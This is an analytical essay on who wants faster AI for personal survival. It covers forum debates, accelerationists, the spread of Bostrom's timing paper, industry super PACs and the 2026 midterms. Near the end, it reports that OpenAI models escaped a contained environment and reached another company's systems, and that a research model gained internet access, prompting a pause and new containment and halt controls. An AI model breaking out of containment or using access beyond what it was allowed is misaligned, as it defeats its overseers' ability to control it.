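The author had spent several years on the edge of the rationalist community, the network of people around LessWrong who try to reason carefully and often worry about AI. In that time, the author had not met anyone who expressed this wish. The author raised it at a few meetups and met suspicion or hostility, but may have misread the reactions. In the post, the author calls the opinion almost taboo, suggests that many people may hold it secretly, and links to an anonymous poll.

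A new American executive order on AI and a British government summit on the subject prompted the post. The author feared that a pause would gain too much momentum for anyone to end it, since governments are better at delaying things than at speeding them up.

The wish is less reckless than it sounds, because its author wanted as much caution as a human lifespan allows. Taken literally, though, it is poor advice for staying alive, since nobody knows when their last possible moment will be. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, a person expected to live another 40 years who aimed for a launch in exactly 40 years would have about a 45 per cent chance of dying first. With the same mortality assumption, her best wait in Bostrom's model is about 14 years, with only about a 4 per cent chance of dying during it.

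The author also mistakenly thought nobody had discussed the idea before. The argument was at least 20 years old, and both *Superintelligence 27* and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had covered it. But those posts discussed what somebody might want, and hardly anyone had written that they wanted it themselves.

Readers gave the post a score of 92 and left 89 comments. At least four commenters agreed outright. One thought people alive today had almost no hope of living much longer without AI's help, and didn't care about a glorious future that didn't include their loved ones or themselves. The commenter has type 1 diabetes and would have died at age eight without insulin. Another supporter had discussed the view with only one person and didn't plan to promote it openly, but would "quietly and strongly support" efforts to bring it about.

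Other commenters were appalled. One called the wish perverse and sociopathic, and would accept their own death and the deaths of everybody's loved ones if a valuable future required it. Another compared the wish to a cartoon villain's morality and expected most people to find it so repellent that publicizing it would help the campaign to stop AGI.

Some people shared the wish and still favoured caution. One fairly young commenter fully agreed with the post but supported a pause, because they thought near-term AGI would probably kill everyone and wanted a few more years first. A doctor in India had very strong personal reasons to want faster AI: a 95-year-old grandfather and a mother with chronic liver disease. But the doctor put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 per cent, and the chance that ordinary medicine would reach longevity escape velocity within 20 years at about 70 per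 cent. On those figures, rushing AI looked more likely to shorten the doctor's life than to lengthen it.

Matthew Barnett, whose case for acceleration came up earlier, questioned how much future generations stood to lose. He argued that even if AI shares human values at first, values will drift over time, so the far future will belong to beings quite unlike us anyway. Safety work would then only delay that outcome, and its value would be easier to compare with that of curing ageing for people now alive. A critic replied that a ten-year-old girl about to be hit by a car has her whole life at stake, even though she would be a very different person in 20 years. Barnett thought a 90-year-old would make a better comparison.

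One supporter found the view "very hard on one's epistemics", meaning that it made thinking straight harder. Someone who longs for AI would love to hear of a safety plan that works, and could easily believe they had found one by becoming a little worse at spotting flaws. The supporter's other example was the belief that slowing AI down wouldn't achieve much, which is also convenient for someone who wants AI soon. The supporter claimed to have resisted the first temptation. This is one person's account of the bias, and nobody has yet measured it by comparing people's risk estimates with what they hope to gain.

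None of this can show how common the view is, because people choose whether to comment. Suppose 2 per cent of a forum's 10,000 readers want AI to arrive in time to save their own lives. If one in ten of them comments on a post about it, and only one in 200 of the other readers does, supporters will write 20 of the 69 comments. A visitor would think nearly a third of the forum agreed. If embarrassment kept the supporters quiet, the visitor might think there were none. An anonymous poll removes the embarrassment but still attracts people who care about the subject.

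The same trade-off looks different when nobody mentions their own survival. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called technoliberal ran an informal poll on whether to give up technological progress for a large reduction in existential risk, and predicted that about 70 per cent would agree. One respondent started at full agreement, then switched to 50 per cent disagreement after deciding that losing people who might have existed is much less bad than the suffering of people who do exist. His position is close to the person-affecting view, and no one in the discussion called him a sociopath for it. He explained that he and his wife would like another child, but that failing to have one would be far less terrible than losing a child they already had.

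### Cosmic aims on X

Effective accelerationists are much more vocal than the LessWrong supporters, and their reasons are much less personal. The earliest known reference to effective accelerationism is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users. The name combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older school of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who wanted to intensify capitalism until it transformed society.

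In December 2023, Forbes identified the best-known of the four, Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis supported the identification. By then the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their profiles under their own names. Followers call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

The movement's founders base their aims on a theory about the origin of life. They say that the universe tends towards greater entropy, roughly the spreading out of energy, and that living things contribute to this by using energy. They conclude that civilisation should use as much energy as it can and spread consciousness through the universe, and that AGI is the way to do it. Verdon describes the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they control.

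These aims would not in themselves help a man with ten years left to live. They could be achieved long after his death, or even without any humans, and some critics object that Verdon seems comfortable with AI replacing humans as the dominant species. The man might still join the movement because it favors the fast AI progress he needs. But most e/acc supporters also think the existential risk from AI is negligible, and people who see hardly any danger don't need a personal reason to accept it.

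In *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a writer for the magazine Mindplex nevertheless argues that fear of death explains many of them. He thinks atheists who see superintelligence as their only escape from oblivion will want to push ahead recklessly. He is himself a counterexample, since he believes in, or at least hopes for, life after death, yet wants AI development to accelerate with only "a very tiny bit of caution" because he thinks creating superintelligent successors is humanity's cosmic duty.

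People make the same accusation against the other side. A forum essay on the different meanings of AI "doom" says that the typical rationalist uses the dream of a friendly superintelligence to stave off the fear of death, and must face mortality again now that the dream seems to be failing. Neither writer offers data. If both were right, fear of death would be common in both camps, so it couldn't explain why they disagree.

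### Reddit

The Reddit forums r/singularity and r/accelerate are about the arrival of transformative AI. Latin Times describes r/accelerate as an alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology for people who favour AI and the singularity and find those two forums too sceptical.

A split like this can make both forums look more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 members are enthusiasts, and 150 of them leave for a new forum along with ten curious sceptics. The new forum is 94 per cent enthusiasts. Their share of the old forum has fallen from 20 per cent to 6, which gives the remaining enthusiasts another reason to leave.

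The best-documented moderation on r/accelerate removed enthusiasts with delusions about AI. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that by the spring of 2025 moderators had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed chatbots for flattering unstable people. The bans suggest that the moderators wanted to keep enthusiasm for AI separate from worship of it, but they don't show that the forum removes critics of fast AI.

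No computational or ethnographic study appears to have measured how often people on either forum want AI sooner because they are ill or old. Researchers could count such posts, but they would need to read them carefully. A woman with multiple sclerosis who writes "I can't wait for AGI" may be expressing hope without wanting anyone to take a risk for her. The diabetic on LessWrong went much further and explicitly put the survival of loved ones ahead of the long-term future.

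### Longevity and cryonics groups

People who campaign against ageing have a reason to want AI, but they also have other projects. Shortly before the 2023 post appeared, one of its commenters suggested on Twitter that an AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to solve ageing quickly. The tweet got far more attention than expected. If the suggestion is right, a campaigner could support both medical AI and a pause on everything more powerful.

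According to the same commenter, the longevity activist Mikhail Batin made the personal case for speed and turned up to oppose a pro-pause event in San Francisco. Yudkowsky argued against that case and asked why people so afraid of dying hadn't signed up for cryonics.

Several people in the thread tried to answer him. Some thought the odds were too low, or that preservation would destroy too much of the information in the brain. The doctor couldn't persuade the 95-year-old grandfather, who in any case lived in a country with no facilities for preserving whole bodies. Another commenter thought the cost and the odds were both tolerable and that people mostly avoided cryonics because it is weird.

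One commenter imagined a man who prefers fast AI because he thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of saving him, while cryonics has a 10 per cent chance. Someone replied that he should compare cryonics with how much hurrying AI would improve his chances. If slower AI would still give him a 15 per cent chance, hurrying adds only five percentage points, and cryonics might add more without endangering anyone else.

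Cryonicists might be less impatient for AI than other people who hope to live for centuries, especially since a hostile AI could destroy frozen people too. But this is an inference from their interests, and apparently nobody has surveyed them about how fast they want AI to develop.

### How the surgery comparison travelled

The 2023 confession mostly stayed on LessWrong. A related but more respectable argument spread much further in February 2026, when Bostrom released his working paper on timing. In the first sentence of the abstract, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In the second, he says that his analysis is from a person-affecting perspective. He warns only in the conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

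When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, he added a note above the abstract advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He wrote that the paper left out important factors that would have to be weighed to judge which timeline was best overall.

Another user couldn't find his post with the site's search function and started a second discussion. This user kept the warning about policy and predicted that once AI-designed drugs look very promising, the public might start to debate rushing towards superintelligence for the sake of health. The user thought Bostrom's analysis could guide that debate, and added that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra incentive to rush.

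The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted Bostrom's abstract in full, with almost no comment. Its readers saw the person-affecting limit but not the warning about policy, which the abstract doesn't include.

Mindplex published one of the more careful summaries on 20 February. It explains the person-affecting view, says that the paper doesn't translate directly into policy, and lists many of the ways a pause could backfire. Bostrom concludes from his fuller model that pauses of months or a small number of years are often best, but even this summary shortened them to "perhaps weeks to months".

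Versions further from the source lost qualifications faster. *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an anonymous repost of a WIRED interview, opens with the claim that Bostrom thinks a small chance of annihilation might be worth the risk. AI Directory's *Nick Bostrom advanced AI risks may be worth it* repeats the point in similar words.

| Version | Risk it presents as possibly worth taking | Mentions the focus on people now alive | Warns that no policy follows |
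| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's abstract, copied by Marginal Revolution | Often a high one | Yes | No |
| Bostrom's LessWrong post | Often a high one | Yes | Yes |
| Mindplex | Up to 97% in the simplest model | Yes | Yes |
| Opening of the WIRED repost | A small one | No | No |
| AI Directory's short summary | A small one | No | No |

The risk quoted in summaries got smaller as the story spread, which made Bostrom's argument sound more moderate than it is. In his basic model, a person with 40 years left to live would launch the AI at a risk of 19 per cent, which few people would call small. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk to cure ageing could read these summaries and conclude that a famous philosopher agreed with them. His argument was much bolder, and he made it from a moral standpoint that he doesn't fully endorse.

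The two short versions also say that AI might free people from a "universal death sentence", meaning ordinary mortality. In the paper's first paragraph, Bostrom instead uses the phrase to describe how extreme he finds Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who he says regard superintelligence as far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death. A footnote adds that American prisoners survive for about 22 years on average after a death sentence, and that the authorities carry out only 16 per cent of such sentences.

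Bostrom worked through the person-affecting case in 2003 and discussed it in his 2014 book, and the paper develops that side of the argument in much more detail. Several retellings instead say that a man who taught the world to fear AI has changed his mind. Mindplex calls the paper a striking evolution in his thinking, and the WIRED repost calls it quite a leap for a "doomer godfather".

Supporters and opponents both simplified the paper into an argument for speed, and many people came to know it that way, although its slogan ends with "slow to berth". According to Mindplex, Beff Jezos praised Bostrom for endorsing accelerationism and said that the greatest existential risk was deceleration. Häggström also read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, and wrote that the thought of policymakers getting hold of it gave him nightmares. Zvi discussed it in the newsletter *AI #156 Part 2*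 under the heading "A Very Bad Paper".

Qubic, a cryptocurrency project with a product to promote, also used the comparison in a commentary with the heading "Surgery, Not Roulette". It claimed that Bostrom's framework had profound implications for the infrastructure used to build AGI. Qubic presumably wants investment in that infrastructure for its own reasons, which need not involve anyone's fear of death.

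### What might make the view spread

Anonymity is an obvious reason people would admit online to things they hide elsewhere. The 2023 author met hostility in person but a mostly serious discussion on LessWrong, and the supporter who had confided in only one person was willing to tell thousands of strangers. But these are only two people, and the founders of e/acc behaved differently. They could have said anything under their pseudonyms, but they talked about thermodynamics rather than their own survival. The 2023 author recognised that this counted against the theory that accelerationists are hiding a wish to survive.

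The evidence for preference falsification is better, though it comes from a few individuals. The quiet supporter clearly holds a view that he or she won't promote in public. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people may adjust what they say about AI timing to fit social norms. In the discussion of his paper, one commenter expected hostility for pointing out that a pause would harm billions of living people, and called this a major taboo on LessWrong. Another replied that many members already fear losing their own lives and their families to AI. It seems that fear for one's own life is acceptable on LessWrong if it leads to caution.

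If people do hide the view, it could spread suddenly. Suppose ten members of a forum share it. One will speak up regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second person needs to hear from two others first, only one ever speaks, though all ten still share the view. A forum's silence is therefore weak evidence of what its members think, and a sudden increase in people voicing the view doesn't prove that anyone has changed their mind.

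People can also exaggerate their selflessness. One commenter on the 2023 post wrote that it is easy to say you would die for civilisation when death is an abstraction, and suspected that far fewer people would do it if somebody handed them the gun. Another thought that social pressure in some circles instead discourages people from rejecting the personal case for speed. Forum posts could therefore overstate or understate the personal motive, depending on the audience.

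Group identity may do more than concealed self-interest to spread the wish for faster AI. A critic in the 2023 thread said the author was not cynical enough in describing people as secretly pursuing their own interests. The critic thought people usually believe sincerely in whatever their tribe believes, and that many e/acc supporters had adopted the style of futurism and libertarianism without ever working out the odds. Labels like "decel" make it easy to tell who belongs, and an investor can quickly add "e/acc" to a profile. This plausibly explains how support for fast AI spreads, but people who join a group for its style pick up the group's reasons, and e/acc's reasons are mostly not about personal survival.

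Identity can also limit selfishness. One self-described egoist rejected the 2023 author's wish and compared acting on it to robbing banks. The commenter said cooperation had given them a comfortable life, and that LessWrong readers would notice someone endangering everybody even if the general public didn't.

There is very little evidence that moderators spread the view by removing dissent. The documented bans on r/accelerate were for delusions. Discussions could become just as one-sided if people chose forums friendlier to their views. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to compare the posts that moderators delete with those that members vote down or never write.

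Of the ways the view spreads, memorable phrases are the easiest to observe. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bostrom wrote that "one could equally maintain" that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The forum essay on "doom" prints the second half as a motto under his name but omits "one could equally maintain", which showed that he was replying to someone. The surgery comparison spread just as easily because it fits in a headline and makes waiting sound dangerous.

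Rules of thumb can also lose their context. A critic on LessWrong describes people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. About 0.76 per cent of humanity dies each year, which is close to that threshold, so the rule seems like common sense to someone who counts only the living. But following it can mean launching at almost any level of danger. If the risk were 60 per cent and fell by half a percentage point a year, someone following the rule would not wait.

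These examples are good evidence that phrases spread and lose their qualifications, but not that the phrases persuade anyone. An experimenter could test this fairly cheaply by giving people the same odds of success and catastrophe, describing the choice to half of them as surgery and to the other half as Russian roulette, and asking everyone how long they would wait.

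## Lobbying, elections and the argument that delay costs lives

A politician who wants faster AI because they are afraid of dying can argue for it without admitting that motive, by saying that slowing AI down will kill patients AI could have cured. People with no personal stake can sincerely make the same argument.

### From a manifesto to a campaign

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

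The manifesto is poor evidence of a personal motive. Andreessen did not say he wanted AI for his own survival, and he doesn't seem to have thought he was accepting a risk to everyone else. Four months earlier, he had compared people who fear extinction from AI to a cult. He also praised free markets and attacked central planning, so someone with no interest in medicine could agree with most of the manifesto.

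A 2023 commentary in Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The second question is hard for him to answer, because if blocking AI that would save lives is murder, releasing AI that kills people is surely no better. We still have to estimate whether AI is more likely to save lives or end them.

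Rules on AI can affect medical research even if nobody wants to slow it down. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. The order only required reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But a pause with similar thresholds could halt the training of a biology model while allowing that of a larger chatbot.

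By 2025 the industry's political groups were using a much milder version of Andreessen's argument. Leading the Future, a network founded that August to support candidates friendly to AI, promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China take the lead or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also quotes the head of government affairs at Andreessen's firm, who warned of losing economic strength and national security. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, talked about beating China. The benefits in the founding statement could include cures, but none of these groups or people accused regulators of killing anyone.

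The industry's main demand in 2026 was one national law instead of 50 state ones. Companies argued that differing state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Someone who mainly wanted a cure could support that demand, but would also have reason to ask for faster clinical trials and more money for medical research.

### How many lives a delay would cost

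"Any deceleration" covers many different policies, and some would cause far fewer deaths than others. Greg Brockman's friend, whom ChatGPT warned about a dangerous antibiotic, was using a product already on the market. Brockman told Shontell that the doctor had only five minutes to read her chart. A halt to training new models would have left that product running, so she would still have got her warning. Such a halt would delay better versions of the product and discoveries that existing models can't make.

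Some of those discoveries may not need general AI. A driverless car, for example, could prevent a crash without being able to do chemistry. But AI companies have commercial and other reasons to build general systems. Brockman said OpenAI considered about 20 ideas for its first commercial product and rejected tools for single fields, such as medicine, because building one would have meant giving up on the "general" in AGI. Instead, it sold developers access to a general model and let them work out what to build with it.

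Specialised tools may not be enough to cure ageing, however, and nobody knows what share of the possible medical benefit depends on general AI.

Clinical trials for a new drug usually take several years, and most drugs that enter them fail, but a delay in AI often still matters. If a cure takes ten years to get from the computer to the patient, inventing it a year later means patients receive it a year later, and people it could have saved die in the meantime. The delay is harmless only if enough other drugs are already waiting for trials. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and 400 are waiting, a year without new drugs would leave no trial place empty, though patients would still lose out if the missing drugs were much better than those in the queue.

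Getting treatments to patients can be an even bigger obstacle. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure most cases with antibiotics since the 1950s. Another cure invented by AI would do little for patients who can't get the existing one.

These invented figures show how these factors change the result. Suppose advanced AI could eventually prevent 30 million of the world's 62 million deaths a year, and specialised tools unaffected by a pause would prevent half of those on schedule. Suppose also that preventing a third of the remaining 15 million depends on clinics and trial places that wouldn't be ready any sooner without a pause. A one-year pause would then lead to 10 million additional deaths.

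Ten million deaths would be terrible, and Andreessen is probably right that a long, broad slowdown would lead to some deaths. But the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.12 percentage points. If a year of safety research removed a tenth of the risk, the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, whenever the risk started above about 1.2 per cent. If AI could have prevented all 62 million deaths from its first day, the risk would have to start above 7.6 per cent.

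Slow trials weaken the personal case for speed more than the public one. In the earlier example, a man has ten years left and a constant yearly risk of death. If a cure were available as soon as AI arrived, a one-year delay in AI would cut his chance of living to receive it by 9.5 percentage points. If the cure took another ten years to reach him, the delay would cut his chance by only 3.5 points, because he would probably be dead by then with or without the delay. The delay's public death toll would fall less, because younger patients would take the place of those who had already died.

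### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its other supporters include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

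Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount in 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. According to Business Insider (2026), Brockman explained on X in December 2025 that the United States had to work with builders and researchers so that AI was "developed responsibly at home" and the country stayed competitive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reports that he also cited public opinion turning against AI. He didn't mention his wife's illness in either explanation.

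Brockman never gave Leading the Future the second $25 million. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, says that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that no outside group represents its views. About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction Leading the Future had become, and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which later claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. The headline of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also attributes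 his decision to pressure from employees.

Brockman's decision to stop giving could fit almost any motive. He might have stopped because the row was slowing down the company he hoped would find a cure for his wife, or because he was thinking about his shares.

The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave to the network's super PACs. He and Brockman have both said that illness in their families shaped their hopes for AI, yet they funded opposite sides. A family illness may explain why someone works on AI, but it can't explain what these two want from Congress.

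### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future's most expensive fight was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The group spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate, and took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI.

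By July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. But political groups can inflate such figures by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a leader and some donors with Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

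In the general election, Leading the Future again spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

| Groups | What they want | Result in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts |
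| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Less political power for the AI industry | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The news site Transformer published a similar verdict on the industry's spending, although Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future entered. The network's opponents also spent more. According to Gage, industry-friendly super PACs spent $27.9 million directly on candidates, while those on the other side spent $44.4 million.

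These results can't show that voters rejected fast AI, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates in Gage's count were Republicans. So were nine of the ten people the two anti-industry groups opposed (the groups are often credited with 11 defeats, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both opposed him). Public First backed candidates from both parties who agreed more closely on AI, and their results followed party lines. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

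Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a lifelong Democrat who gave that answer could have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI. The ballot measures are clearer evidence, since people voted directly on data centres and the industry lost 40 out of 41. Even so, voters may have opposed local data centres more because of electricity bills than because of superintelligence.

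Hashim reports that Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models, partly because its members are now less afraid of the industry's money. Trump would still have to sign the bill.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. Technology and AI companies also spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Quartz, but Congress twice rejected a ban on state AI rules that year.

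### When developers hold back

A developer can also choose to hold back. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a contained environment and interacted with the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That week Brockman told Shontell about a separate case in which OpenAI had taken a model down and added safeguards.

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a later, bigger halt. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains those models without live internet access and has its strongest ones continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It requires a review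 before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

If AI could prevent every death, and a company's two-week pause delayed that by two weeks, about 2.4 million people would die who could have been saved. Hardly anyone would describe such a pause that way. Customers could keep using existing models, and the company might make up some of the lost time afterwards.

The company could pause without a treaty, a new law or the consent of its rivals. It would also have a specific fault to fix, so it would be fairly clear when work could start again. A pause to make superintelligence safe would have no clear end, because nobody knows how to tell when that work is finished. The company would also have commercial reasons to pause, since a model that escapes can damage its maker's business long before it threatens humanity. It would probably lose little ground in the race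 by pausing for two weeks, though it could lose its whole position if the pause lasted two years.

Even the man with ten years left would have only about a four-in-a-thousand chance of dying during those two weeks. People with very different motives can therefore all accept short pauses, so we can infer little about leaders' motives from them.

### Other reasons to oppose regulation

Profit alone could explain the large donations. If Brockman expected strict rules to cut the value of his almost $30 billion stake in OpenAI by 1 per cent, he stood to lose about $300 million. A $25 million gift would then have paid for itself if it had more than a one-in-12 chance of preventing those rules. The Decoder suggests that large donors may also hope for access to the administration. Supporters of regulation can also have a financial interest, since Anthropic could gain from rules that its competitors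 find harder to meet.

Concern about competition with China fits many of Leading the Future's statements, but it doesn't fully explain the network's choice of targets. These include supporters of both stricter rules and moratoriums on data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). A moratorium might well help China, but a requirement to publish safety plans probably wouldn't slow American companies much. Someone mainly worried about China should also be willing to accept strict limits if Beijing accepted them.

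Distrust of government is another plausible motive. In May 2026, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, supported an Illinois bill on AI but opposed its requirement for outside audits of the most capable models. According to Gizmodo, it said that audits could be useful but might become politicised, or be ineffective if officials lacked expertise. That is a reasonable worry about a bad audit system, but a company that only wanted to avoid the expense could say the same thing. Offering the company audits by experts independent of the government would show which motive it had.

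Some donors may not believe in the danger. If Andreessen thinks fears of extinction resemble a cult's beliefs, he can oppose a slowdown for the sake of the sick, his investments or both without thinking he is risking anyone's life.

A donor can easily have all of these motives at once, and each would lead to much the same donation. Leading the Future's public record can be explained without a fear of death, and none of its main donors appears to have said that he gave money to live longer.

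### What would reveal a personal motive

The best evidence would be a first-hand statement that connects the motive to the policy. An email in which a donor told a friend, "I'm funding this because I won't live to see AI if they pause it", would be much stronger evidence than an investment in longevity research. Private writing sometimes becomes public, as Brockman's Slack message and journal did, but the message was about a distraction at work and the journal entries were about money and control.

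Brockman wrote about his wife's diagnosis in January 2024, but the couple made their large political donations in 2025, when Congress was debating the ban on state rules and Leading the Future was starting up. The timing fits a response to politics better than a response to illness, but it is weak evidence because a person can worry privately for years before finding a way to act.

A researcher could compare many donors' ages and health with the amounts they gave, controlling for how much each had invested in AI. Federal filings list donors and amounts, but few people give millions. Reliably detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 donors, and most donors' health is private. The filings may also be incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI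 Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Asking donors about a specific policy might reveal more about their motives than studying their past gifts. Congress could consider a two-year pause on the most powerful general models that exempted specialised medical AI and paid for more clinical trials. An investor worried about profits would probably oppose it, as would someone worried about China unless China joined. A donor who wanted only to save a sick relative might support it if she thought the exempted tools were likely to produce a treatment in time. If she thought only superintelligence could save her relative, she would oppose the pause too, and her answer alone would not distinguish her from the investor. An interviewer would also have to ask what she expected the medical tools to achieve, and whether she would change her mind if they did better than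 that.
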